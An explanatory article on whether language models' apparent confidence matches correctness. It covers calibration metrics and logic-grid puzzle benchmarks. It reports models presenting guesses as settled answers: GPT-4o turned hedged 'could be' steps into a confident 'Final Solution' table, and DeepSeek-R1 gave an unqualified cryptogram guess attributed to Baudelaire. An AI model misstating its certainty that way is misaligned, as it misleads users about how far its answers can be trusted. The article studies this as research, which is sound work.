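# Confident-sounding answers from language models and whether they are correct

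## What apparent confidence is and how it is compared with correctness

Chatbots built on large language models often state wrong answers as firmly as right ones. For example, a chatbot given a logic puzzle may return a complete table headed "Solution" in which one row contradicts a clue. Neither the table nor its introduction marks that row as less certain than the others.

Apparent confidence is how certain an answer seems to a reader, judging by its wording, format and lack of caveats. It may track correctness closely, loosely or not at all, and only measurement can show which. Measuring this requires choosing what counts as confidence, what counts as a correct answer, and which statistic to compare them with. Studies differ on all three choices, so two studies with seemingly contradictory results may have measured different things.

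### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again, often hundreds of times. A network trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text is called a base model. Developers then adapt it by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, as Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. This post-training turns a base model into the chatbot that the public uses, by means of example conversations, people's ratings of competing answers, or automatic rewards, such as for maths answers that match the key.

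This procedure does not attach a measure of certainty to the text. If a user asks for one, the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its reply. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a response as a reasoning trace, an answer and a confidence value, which the model generates last, conditional on the question, the reasoning and the answer. A "95%" generated this way may carry information about whether the answer is right, but that needs to be checked.

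### Five signals of confidence

Epistemic markers are words and phrases that signal certainty or doubt, such as "definitely" or "I think". An answer without them can still seem certain because of its tone and format. Readers take a flat declarative sentence like "She was born in 1961" as a statement of fact, and a numbered derivation or a table with no empty cells also conveys certainty. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) group hedging, expressions of doubt and refusals together as behavioural signals, and point out that these are what users actually read and interpret.

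Verbalized confidence is a degree of certainty that the model writes out when asked, as a percentage or as a phrase such as "very high". A percentage can be used directly in a formula, but a phrase must first be converted to a number, and the choice of number affects the result. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, space seven phrases evenly from 0 for "very low" to 1.0 for "very high". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, use five words, each assigned the midpoint of a 20-point interval, so the top word is 0.9. If 90% of the answers a model gives with the top phrase are correct, the model is overconfident by 10 points on the first scale and perfectly calibrated on the second. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* argues against fixed numbers because people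 use a phrase like "high confidence" for a range, perhaps 80 to 100%.

Token-probability confidence comes from the model's own output distribution. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its *T* tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Researchers often take the *T*-th root of the product so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. Lin and colleagues raise the deeper problem that the product measures uncertainty about a string of words, whereas the reader cares about the claim. "1961", "in August 1961" and "he was born in 1961" all give the same year but split the probability among them, so each can look improbable even if the model would hardly ever give a different year. One way around this is to show the model its finished answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of the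 token "True". Outsiders often cannot use either method on commercial systems, because many closed models do not expose token probabilities. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives this limitation as one reason for the turn to verbalized confidence.

Agreement across repeated samples can be measured from the text alone. Researchers put the same question to the model 16 or 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how many answers match in meaning. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) spell out the usually unstated assumption that the spread of sampled answers equals the model's uncertainty about the world. This assumption can fail because a model that has picked up a common misconception can repeat it in every sample.

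Even within a single model, some signals can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones better than others, so a claim that a model's confidence is uninformative means little unless it specifies the signal. Matta and colleagues put 1,500 short factual questions to an open reasoning model of the Qwen family and measured, for each signal, how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where chance is 50%. The figure was about 56% for percentages the model wrote out, 60% for the probability of "True", and 83% for agreement across samples.

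### Three ways for a firm answer to fail

The clearest failure is a wrong answer stated firmly. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook's research laboratory. When asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier, BlenderBot answered feathers and gave a reason. The only correct answer is that they weigh the same, and a phrase of doubt would have warned the reader that the reply might be wrong.

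An incomplete answer presented as complete is harder to score. Suppose someone asks which countries border Chad and gets a list of five, all correct, when there are six. The list falsely implies that it is complete, and a reader who checks each entry will not find the error. The usual formulas require every answer to be marked correct or incorrect, but one researcher might mark the whole list wrong while another counts five correct assertions and no errors. Mielke and colleagues faced a related choice with answers that were right but included a false addition, and they counted these as correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat the scoring of free-form text as an open research problem for this reason.

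A model may also give a definite answer to a question that has no single correct one, such as a puzzle whose clues allow two solutions or a question that leaves out the year it refers to. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the question and extra knowledge cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which training or a search could supply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the standard measures treat both alike, although a model should abstain when a question is ambiguous and look things up when it lacks knowledge. If a model gives one of two valid solutions to a puzzle, the answer fits every clue but wrongly implies that no other solution does.

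Benchmarks often exclude underdetermined questions by design. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) excluded ambiguous questions as far as possible, to study uncertainty that comes from gaps in the model's knowledge rather than from the question. This design is reasonable, but good scores on such data are weak evidence of how a model handles underdetermined questions.

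### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Calibration describes a set of answers and cannot be checked on a single one. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of how high the confidence is on average.

The commonest measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *N* answers into *M* bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

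$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

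For both measures, lower is better. A separate measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is used for discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation.

Take ten questions and three imaginary models, each of which answers six correctly and four wrongly. They differ only in the confidence they attach.

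| Model | Confidence on the six correct answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% | 20% | 0.14 | 0.022 | 1 |

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0.30. Its Brier score is the average of six squared errors of 0.01 and four of 0.81. Model B gives every answer 60% confidence and is correct 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence does not help tell correct answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is still 0.24, because a perfectly calibrated model scores zero only if all its probabilities are 0 or 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same 60% case to argue that calibration alone cannot eliminate a model's errors.

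Model C is more useful than Model B for most purposes, although B would rank first of the three by ECE alone. C is underconfident by 10 points on its six correct answers and overconfident by 20 points on its four wrong ones, which gives it a weighted ECE of 0.14, worse than B's. But a user who discarded every answer with confidence below 50% would keep all six correct answers and remove all four wrong ones.

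Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration either. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) makes this point with a pair of answers. Suppose a fourth model attaches 52% to the six correct answers and 51% to the four wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, although no reader would make much of a one-point difference. Its ECE depends on the bins. It is 0.49 with a separate bin for each value, but only 0.08 with ten bins of equal width, because both values then fall into the same bin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that those who report ECE rarely justify their choice of bins.

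A confidence signal can have an AUROC clearly better than chance and still be a poor filter for wrong answers. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulate a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the answers it still gives are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model must also withhold 52% of its correct answers, even though its simulated confidence is well calibrated. At 0.85 it still withholds about 28% of them, and the share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

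### What else moves the scores

Calibration scores depend on how hard the questions are. If Model A is given an easier set and gets nine out of ten right, its ECE falls from 0.30 to zero, although it still states 90% confidence in every answer. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) analyses the general case, in which two models can have the same spread of confidence on their correct answers and the same spread on their wrong ones, but get different calibration scores because one is right more often. A newer model may therefore have a lower ECE because it answers more questions correctly, without any change in how it signals doubt.

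A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on particular subjects. Suppose Model B's six correct answers were all about geography and its four wrong ones all about chemistry. Its ECE on the whole set is zero, but it is underconfident by 40 points on geography and overconfident by 60 on chemistry. A student who asks only about chemistry would see only the overconfidence. Matta and colleagues state more generally that calibration is a property of a confidence signal on a particular set of questions, and that a benchmark result does not guarantee calibration on any subgroup within it.

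The result also depends on when confidence is measured. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares a model's confidence before it solves a problem with its confidence afterwards. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.50 before and 0.79 after, so its confidence predicted its errors no better than chance before it solved the problem and fairly well afterwards.

### Faithful calibration

All of these measures compare confidence with the truth. Faithful calibration compares a model's words with its internal uncertainty. In the definition of Yona and colleagues, each claim *A* in a response has a decisiveness, dec(*A*), which is the probability that a reader would give to the claim judging by the response alone. This is apparent confidence, applied to a single claim. Each claim also has an intrinsic confidence, conf(*A*), which the researchers estimate by sampling 20 further answers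 and taking the share that do not contradict the claim. For a response with *n* claims,

$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A) - \mathrm{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model writes, without any hedge, that Barack Obama was born in 1961, but 8 of the 20 further answers give another year. Decisiveness is about 1 and intrinsic confidence is 0.6, so faithfulness is 0.6. The date is right, but the wording is unfaithful because it hides how easily the model could have produced a different one. A model that gives the same wrong year every time and states it firmly scores the full 1. Yona and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, accept this consequence and call such errors "honest mistakes". They argue that faithfulness is more attainable than correctness because it requires a match with the model's own state rather than with the world. Faithfulness therefore gives readers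 only part of what they need to judge whether the table in front of them is correct.

Under the plain average, a model that is always firm gets a faithfulness score equal to its average intrinsic confidence, so if it is usually consistent, it scores well without ever expressing doubt. The researchers therefore also average the score evenly across levels of intrinsic confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains that on this adjusted scale, 1 means that wording matches confidence exactly, 0.5 means that the two are unrelated, and 0 means that the model hedges when certain and is firm when unsure.

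Decisiveness is the least reliable part of the measurement because a second language model usually scores it. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) rewrote 300 short answers to include hedges and compared such judges' scores with human ratings. Their best combination of judge and instructions reached a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings. The 2024 study's scoring set-up reached only 0.21 on the same test, although that study had found broad agreement with human judgements on 100 answers. Small differences in faithfulness between models therefore deserve some caution.

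### Where the research began

Forecasters and statisticians have long studied calibration, and researchers were studying it in neural networks before chatbots existed. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that classifiers had become more accurate but less well calibrated. Two 2022 papers studied the calibration of the confidence a language model expresses in words.

The BlenderBot study by Mielke and colleagues, first posted in 2020, introduced the term linguistic calibration for a match between the doubt or confidence in a model's wording and the likelihood that its answer is correct. The researchers put trivia questions to the chatbot, which was built for small talk and got only 4.8% right. It worded 29% of its answers confidently, and 14% of those were correct. That is very poor calibration, but the confident answers were still much more likely to be correct than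 the others, of which the same figures imply only about 1% were correct. The researchers then trained a separate predictor on the chatbot's internal representations to estimate whether an answer was right, and used its estimate to adjust the wording.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's large base model, on about 10,000 arithmetic questions. Each question was paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label, which was the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right. They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic, using the Brier score, where lower is better. On questions with several correct answers, its written percentages scored 0.22, against 0.37 for token probabilities and 0.34 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, the written percentages did no better than the constant guess (0.155 against 0.153), and token probabilities did best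 at 0.10. So a model could learn to state its confidence informatively, but what it learned carried over unevenly to new kinds of questions.

Specialists now use these measures routinely, but developers use them less often. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They offer the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some calibration figures.

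## Logic-grid puzzles: full tables, blank cells and wrong answers

A logic-grid puzzle names a few people or houses and several categories of attributes, and gives clues that together determine which attributes belong to each one. Solvers also call it a zebra puzzle, after a famous example that asks who owns the zebra. These puzzles are useful for comparing how confident an answer sounds with whether it is correct, because a reader can check the answer from the puzzle alone. A well-made puzzle has exactly one solution, so every cell is either right or wrong. The answer is usually a table, which can look finished even when some entries are wrong.

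### A three-house puzzle

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, illustrate their collection with a small example. Three houses stand in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Each has one occupant (Eric, Peter or Arnold), one favourite drink (milk, water or tea) and one hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). The six clues, slightly reworded, are:

1. Arnold does not live in house 1.
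2. Eric is the milk drinker.
3. The photographer does not live in house 1.
4. The cook lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold is the water drinker.
6. The milk drinker does not live in house 2.

Without the clues, each category allows 3! = 6 arrangements, so there are 6³ = 216 possible tables. The milk drinker is the best place to start. The milk drinker has a neighbour to the left (clue 4), so cannot live in house 1, and clue 6 rules out house 2, which leaves house 3. The milk drinker is Eric (clue 2), and the cook lives in house 2 (clue 4). Arnold cannot live in house 1 (clue 1) or Eric's house, so he lives in house 2 and Peter lives in house 1. Arnold drinks water (clue 5), which leaves tea for Peter. The photographer cannot live in house 1 (clue 3) or in house 2, where the cook lives, so Eric is the photographer and Peter gardens.

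| House | Name | Drink | Hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | tea | gardening |
| 2 | Arnold | water | cooking |
| 3 | Eric | milk | photography |

Now suppose that a chatbot returns this table instead:

| House | Name | Drink | Hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | tea | photography |
| 2 | Arnold | water | cooking |
| 3 | Eric | milk | gardening |

This table satisfies five of the six clues and breaks clue 3. Seven of its nine cells are right, each hobby appears exactly once, and the two wrong cells look no different from the others. A different mistake, swapping Peter and Arnold together with their drinks, would also break only one clue, clue 1, but would make four cells wrong. Because the solution is unique, each of the 215 other tables breaks at least one clue. Some break only one, so a reader needs to check all six to be sure of catching an error.

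### Completed and correct in LR²Bench

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LR²Bench*, measured completeness and correctness separately. Their benchmark has 850 problems, of which 200 are logic-grid puzzles and the rest are sudokus, crosswords, cryptograms and two other kinds of word puzzle. They gave them to 16 models. Each problem divides into *N* subtasks, such as the cells of a table. If $p_i$ is the model's entry for subtask *i*, $g_i$ the correct entry and $\varnothing$ a blank, then the completion ratio, subtask accuracy and exact match are

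$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}(p_i \neq \varnothing), \qquad \text{S-Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}(p_i = g_i), \qquad \mathrm{EM} = \mathbb{I}(\text{S-Acc} = 1)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The wrong three-house table above has a completion ratio of 1, a subtask accuracy of 7/9 (about 0.78) and an exact match of 0.

The next table gives percentages for five of the models, first averaged over the six kinds of problem and then for the logic-grid puzzles alone. DeepSeek-R1, o1-preview and QwQ-32B-Preview are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. GPT-4o and the small Mistral-7B are conventional chat models. All five date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are out of date.

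| Model | All: completion | All: subtask accuracy | All: exact match | Grids: completion | Grids: subtask accuracy | Grids: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 43.7 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 39.3 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 58.4 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 42.5 |
| o1-preview | 96.3 | 58.7 | 23.6 | 99.0 | 68.8 | 41.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 65.0 | 26.6 | 8.5 | 78.5 | 46.3 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.8 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 19.1 | 0.0 |

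GPT-4o filled in nearly everything but solved about one problem in thirty. On the logic grids, Mistral-7B had a completion ratio of 97% and solved none of the 200 puzzles.

The breakdown by size is more informative because it holds the model fixed. The logic grids have four rows and between four and seven categories. DeepSeek-R1 solved 90% of the four-category puzzles (45 of 50), 36% of those with five, 16% of those with six (8 of 50) and 28% of those with seven. Its completion ratio was 100% at every size, so a user would have received a full table every time. If a reader used completeness as the confidence signal, R1's AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

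Chen and colleagues reproduce one of GPT-4o's failures in full. The puzzle matches four commuters with their anniversaries, their means of transport and the actors they are related to. After going through the nine clues, GPT-4o wrote that Kayla "could be" Morgan Freeman's cousin, that Bradley "could be" the skateboard rider and that Asher "could be" Tom Cruise's cousin. Under the heading "Final Solution", it entered all three in the table as facts. Kayla's entry was right and the other two were wrong. Leaving aside the dates, five of the table's twelve cells were wrong. According to one clue, the 10-speed rider's anniversary is January 28 or November 23, but GPT-4o assigned that bike to Kayla, whose date is March 6.

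GPT-4o's working therefore contained some signs of doubt, which disappeared when it filled in the table. The researchers chose this response to illustrate a lack of checking, so it doesn't show how often doubt is lost this way.

### Accuracy by grid, by cell and by size

ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of the 25 combinations of two to six houses and two to six categories. A program builds each puzzle by drawing a random solution and listing clues that are true of it. It then deletes clues at random for as long as a solver program confirms that only one solution remains. A puzzle with *N* houses and *M* categories has $(N!)^M$ candidate tables, or 216 for the example above and about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ for six houses and six categories.

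Lin and colleagues report accuracy for whole grids and for individual cells. All figures in the table below are percentages. The middle rows group the puzzles by number of candidate tables.

| Correct | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 (best of three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All grids | 12.8 | 31.7 | 36.2 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| Grids with under 10³ candidates | 39.4 | 80.0 | 84.7 | 98.4 | 97.2 |
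| Grids with 10³ to 10⁶ | 0.7 | 19.6 | 28.9 | 95.7 | 92.1 |
| Grids with 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 73.5 | 78.0 |
| Grids with over 10¹⁰ | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 28.5 | 42.5 |
| Single cells | 13.7 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 80.5 | 78.7 |

GPT-4o got half of the cells right but fewer than a third of the grids. Someone who found one correct cell would have learned little about the rest of the table. The cell score for o1 is lower than its grid score, even though every cell in a correct grid is correct. This is probably because the researchers pooled the cells of all puzzles, so the large puzzles, which o1 failed more often, counted for more.

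The same model can also produce different tables for the same puzzle. When Lin and colleagues drew 128 answers per puzzle from GPT-4o, at least one was right for 69.1% of the puzzles, compared with 31.7% for a single answer. So for at least 37% of the puzzles, GPT-4o could produce the right table but gave a wrong one when asked once. A user who asks once sees one complete table and can't tell that another attempt might have produced a different one that looked just as complete.

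Taking many answers or asking the model to check its answer helped only a little. Taking 32 answers and picking the one whose entries were most common raised GPT-4o's grid accuracy to 38.0%. Telling the model that its answer might be incorrect and asking it to look for mistakes raised accuracy to 33.0%, but a second round lowered it to 32.1%.

The explanation that comes with a table is also an unreliable guide to whether the table is correct. On the larger puzzles, GPT-4o wrote longer visible explanations than the o1 models and still failed. The o1 models' visible explanations often skipped steps, even when the solution was right. The researchers describe steps such as ruling out houses 1, 4 and 5 for a person and concluding that he "must" be in house 3, without mentioning house 2. o1-preview usually generated more hidden reasoning when it got a puzzle wrong, so the length of that reasoning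 gives some indication of correctness. But users do not see that text, and harder puzzles also lead to longer reasoning.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, examined how language models reason through these puzzles. They collected 274 puzzles into a set called GridPuzzle and gave them to five models. GPT-4 did best, with 14 correct tables (5.1%). Claude 3 got ten right, Gemini got four, Llama 2 got one and Mistral got none.

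The researchers split each solution into sentences and sorted them into four categories by whether the premise was right and whether the conclusion was right. A fifth category covers sentences that draw no conclusion, most of which restate a clue. The researchers developed this scheme by reading 150 solutions themselves, then had GPT-4o apply it to all 1,370. In a sample of 20 solutions, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs on about 86% of the steps, so the shares below are approximate.

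| Type of step | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No conclusion | 35.6% | 35.8% |
| Right premise, right conclusion | 46.7% | 16.6% |
| Right premise, wrong conclusion | 11.0% | 23.8% |
| Wrong premise, wrong conclusion | 6.5% | 22.9% |
| Wrong premise, right conclusion | 0.2% | 0.8% |

More than 80% of GPT-4's steps contained no error, but about 95% of its tables were wrong. Its solutions had about 21 steps, and on average between three and four of them reached a wrong conclusion. One wrong conclusion can be enough to make the table wrong. The errors tended to come in the second half of a solution, so a reader who checked only the first few steps would usually have stopped before reaching one.

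Nine subcategories describe the errors in more detail. The two most common were wrong reasoning from a correct premise and wrong elimination, where the model doesn't rule out every option the clues exclude. Others include invented facts, missing information, unjustified assumptions and errors carried over from an earlier step.

The paper's example closely resembles the made-up wrong table above. Four dieters have lost 3, 5, 7 and 9 pounds. According to one clue, the gluten-free dieter lost 2 pounds more than Raymond. Raymond lost 3, so the gluten-free dieter must be Wesley, who lost 5. The model instead gave Wesley the dairy-free diet, then wrote that the only remaining diet for Tom, who lost 9 pounds, was gluten-free. It had swapped two cells and presented the wrong entry as the result of a completed elimination.

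### How newer models do

*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that covers more than logic grids. It contains 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists post riddles, ciphers, logic grids and other problems and mark the answer they accept. Nine models attempted the same 255 text-only puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest with 74.8%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 66.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 51.1%, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.3%.

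Six of the nine models solved between 60% and 94% of the puzzles that the site's users had tagged "logical-deduction". For those six, this was the easiest or second-easiest of the twelve most frequent puzzle types. The tag covers more than logic grids, and each tag had only 13 to 89 puzzles, so these figures are rough. Even so, GPT-4o's 3.5% on the LR²Bench grids seems a poor guide to current models.

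Giving the same puzzle to a second model also helps less than one might hope. Opus 5.5 failed 73% of the puzzles that GPT-6.1 Sol failed, and 28% of all the puzzles in that comparison. Sharma and colleagues counted shared failures, which may include cases where the two models gave different wrong answers. A user who compared those answers would at least have noticed the disagreement.

### What a blank means

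Most incomplete answers in LR²Bench came from models failing to finish the puzzle, rather than holding back where they were unsure, as people usually do when they leave a crossword square empty. Chen and colleagues found that many models started repeating themselves, often after running into a contradiction, and continued until they reached the maximum response length. QwQ-32B-Preview repeated itself less, but it kept trying one possibility after another without reaching a conclusion.

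The scores also suggest that each response either had a full table or counted as entirely blank, because every completion ratio reported for the 200 logic grids corresponds to a whole number of puzzles. If so, QwQ's 78.5% means that it produced 157 full tables and 43 were missing, rather than that it left a fifth of the cells open in each table. It solved 39 puzzles, so 118 of its 157 full tables were wrong. GPT-4o produced 200 full tables and got 193 wrong. QwQ gave fewer wrong tables partly because it often failed to finish.

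A missing answer can be a sign that a puzzle is difficult, because models tend to run out of time or space on the problems that are hardest for them. Sharma and colleagues allowed 600 seconds per call and at first left puzzles without a result out of the accuracy figures. No model had chosen to abstain on these puzzles. When the researchers reran some of them and obtained answers, the score of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 65.0% to 62.9%, and that of Grok 4.7 fell from 55.0% to 50.6%.

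This also complicates comparisons between models. Scoring for completion favours a model that guesses over one that stops, while ignoring missing answers makes a slow model look better than it is. Under either method, a deliberate "I could not determine this cell" counts the same as a response that broke off.

### How the required format shapes the answer

Some of the firmness in these answers comes from the test formats. The ZebraLogic prompt contains a solved example, followed by an answer form with an empty field for each name, drink and hobby. The GridPuzzle prompt has the model fill each slot of a table with the "correct option". The LR²Bench prompt for logic grids also contains worked examples, and it requires the final solution in a fixed, machine-readable format. None of these forms has a place for marking a cell as a guess. GPT-4o was free to write "could be" in its working on the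 four commuters, but the form that followed had fields only for a name, a vehicle and an actor.

Puzzling-Bench goes further and requires each reply to end with a line that begins "ANSWER:". If that line is missing, a second call shows the model the end of its reply and tells it to commit to one answer. If that also fails, the scoring program takes the last line that is not empty. A reply that hedges between several answers counts as wrong. These rules are sensible for measuring how many puzzles a model can solve, and automatic scoring would be difficult without something like them. But under them a model can lose marks, and never gain any, by expressing doubt between two answers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how firmly a model would word its answer if a user pasted in a puzzle. Transcripts published by bloggers are closer to ordinary use.

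The benchmarks do not score tone, so a table introduced with "this is my best guess" gets the same marks as the same table introduced with "here is the verified solution". For the models tested, the scores show that a complete table was weak evidence of a correct one. We cannot tell from the scores how much the model's habits contributed to complete but wrong tables and how much the instructions it received did.

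Some of the model reasoning in LR²Bench suggests that the instructions mattered. Chen and colleagues read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to cryptograms, which are quotations in a substitution cipher, and found that in 39 of them the model abandoned the full solution and gave its most likely guess. In one, R1's reasoning mentions the time spent and "the need to provide an answer", then moves to a guess based on the themes of the quotation's author, Charles Baudelaire. Its final answer is a polished sentence about beauty and truth, attributed to Baudelaire without a caveat, that has eight words where the cipher has seventeen.

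## Puzzles with several solutions or none

Every puzzle in the previous section had exactly one solution, so a full table was the right kind of answer, even if some of its entries were wrong. Removing a single clue can leave a puzzle with several solutions, and adding one can leave it with none. A model that still answers with a full table may be presenting one of several solutions as the only one, or giving a solution where none exists.

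### One clue fewer, one clue more

Take the three-house puzzle and delete clue 3, which kept the photographer out of house 1. The other five clues still fix every name and every drink, and they still put the cook in house 2. They no longer settle which of Peter and Eric is the photographer and which is the gardener. Seven of the nine cells are forced, and the accurate answer leaves two open:

| House | Name | Drink | Hobby |
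|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | tea | photography or gardening |
| 2 | Arnold | water | cooking |
| 3 | Eric | milk | whichever of the two Peter does not have |

The puzzle now has two complete solutions, the original and one in which Peter is the photographer and Eric is the gardener. The second was the example of a wrong table in the previous section, but it now satisfies every clue.

Both full tables satisfy every clue, but giving either one without comment wrongly implies that the clues determine Peter's hobby. A reader would have to find the other table, or notice that no step in the reasoning determines the last two cells, to discover the error.

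If clue 3 is restored and a seventh clue places Arnold in the third house, none of the 216 possible tables satisfies all seven clues. Clues 4 and 6 put the milk drinker in house 3, and by clue 2 the milk drinker is Eric, so Arnold cannot live there. The original solution satisfies every clue but the seventh, so a chatbot could return it and look almost entirely right. An accurate answer would state that the puzzle has no solution and, ideally, name the clashing clues.

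*Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, applies a similar standard to its "refusal" questions. These come from submissions that the benchmark's makers rejected as flawed, underspecified or without a unique answer. A model has to point out that the question has no well-defined answer as written, ideally with a brief explanation. It gets no credit for a specific answer given as if the question were sound, or for a refusal that does not engage with the mathematics.

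### Many solutions and one favourite

Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, studied which solution a model gives when several are valid. They took 48 ZebraLogic puzzles with three or four houses and removed clues until two, three or four solutions remained. They also wrote 72 symbolic problems that match five entities to five values, one each, with a list of exclusions ("E1 is not in V2") that leaves two, four or six solutions. Four open-weight models answered each problem 32 times: Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, and the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

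The answers clustered heavily on one solution per problem, which the researchers call the model's default. On the ZebraLogic puzzles with four solutions, the default made up 65–78% of valid answers. If the models had chosen uniformly at random, the figure would have been about 35% rather than 25%, because one solution usually appears more often than the others by chance in 32 draws. On the symbolic problems with six solutions, the default made up 58–72%, compared with 26% expected from random choice.

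Different models also tended to have the same default. Any two of the three smaller models shared a default on 66–77% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, compared with about 39% if they had chosen independently at random. The largest model shared its default with each of the others on 72–95%.

The models could usually produce the rarer solutions too. When Hou and Tang added a clue that ruled out all but one solution, the models found the remaining one in 77–100% of attempts on ZebraLogic, and they did about as well on the rare solutions as on the default. An extra clue also makes a puzzle easier, so their success doesn't show that they had considered the alternatives when they first answered.

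Models were not overclaiming when they gave a single solution, because the prompts required one. The ZebraLogic prompt stated that some clues had been removed and that "Any arrangement that satisfies every clue is acceptable", and it required one final grid. The symbolic prompt prohibited alternative final answers. The experiment therefore shows which solution models pick, but not whether they would warn a user who believed there was only one.

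### Which solution becomes the default

Hou and Tang could often predict the default with a simple search rule. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo must each give a talk on a different day, Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and Ben is away on Wednesday. Four schedules are possible. The search tries the days in the order the problem lists them, goes back if it gets stuck, and stops at the first complete schedule. If it takes people in name order, Ann gets Monday, Ben Tuesday and Cleo Wednesday. If it starts with the person who has the fewest options, Ben gets Monday, Ann Tuesday and Cleo Wednesday.

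The models behaved more like the second search. The researchers recorded both rules' predictions for 48 new symbolic problems before collecting any answers, and showed each problem in four versions. Where the rules disagreed, 42–48% of responses from the three smaller models matched the fewest-options rule and 11–16% matched name order. Across all versions, the fewest-options rule predicted the most frequent answer 63–69% of the time, compared with 21% for a random guess. The rule describes only the answers, not the computation inside the model. The entity with the fewest options is also the one the exclusions mention most often, so the experiment could not show whether the number of options or the number of mentions explained the answers.

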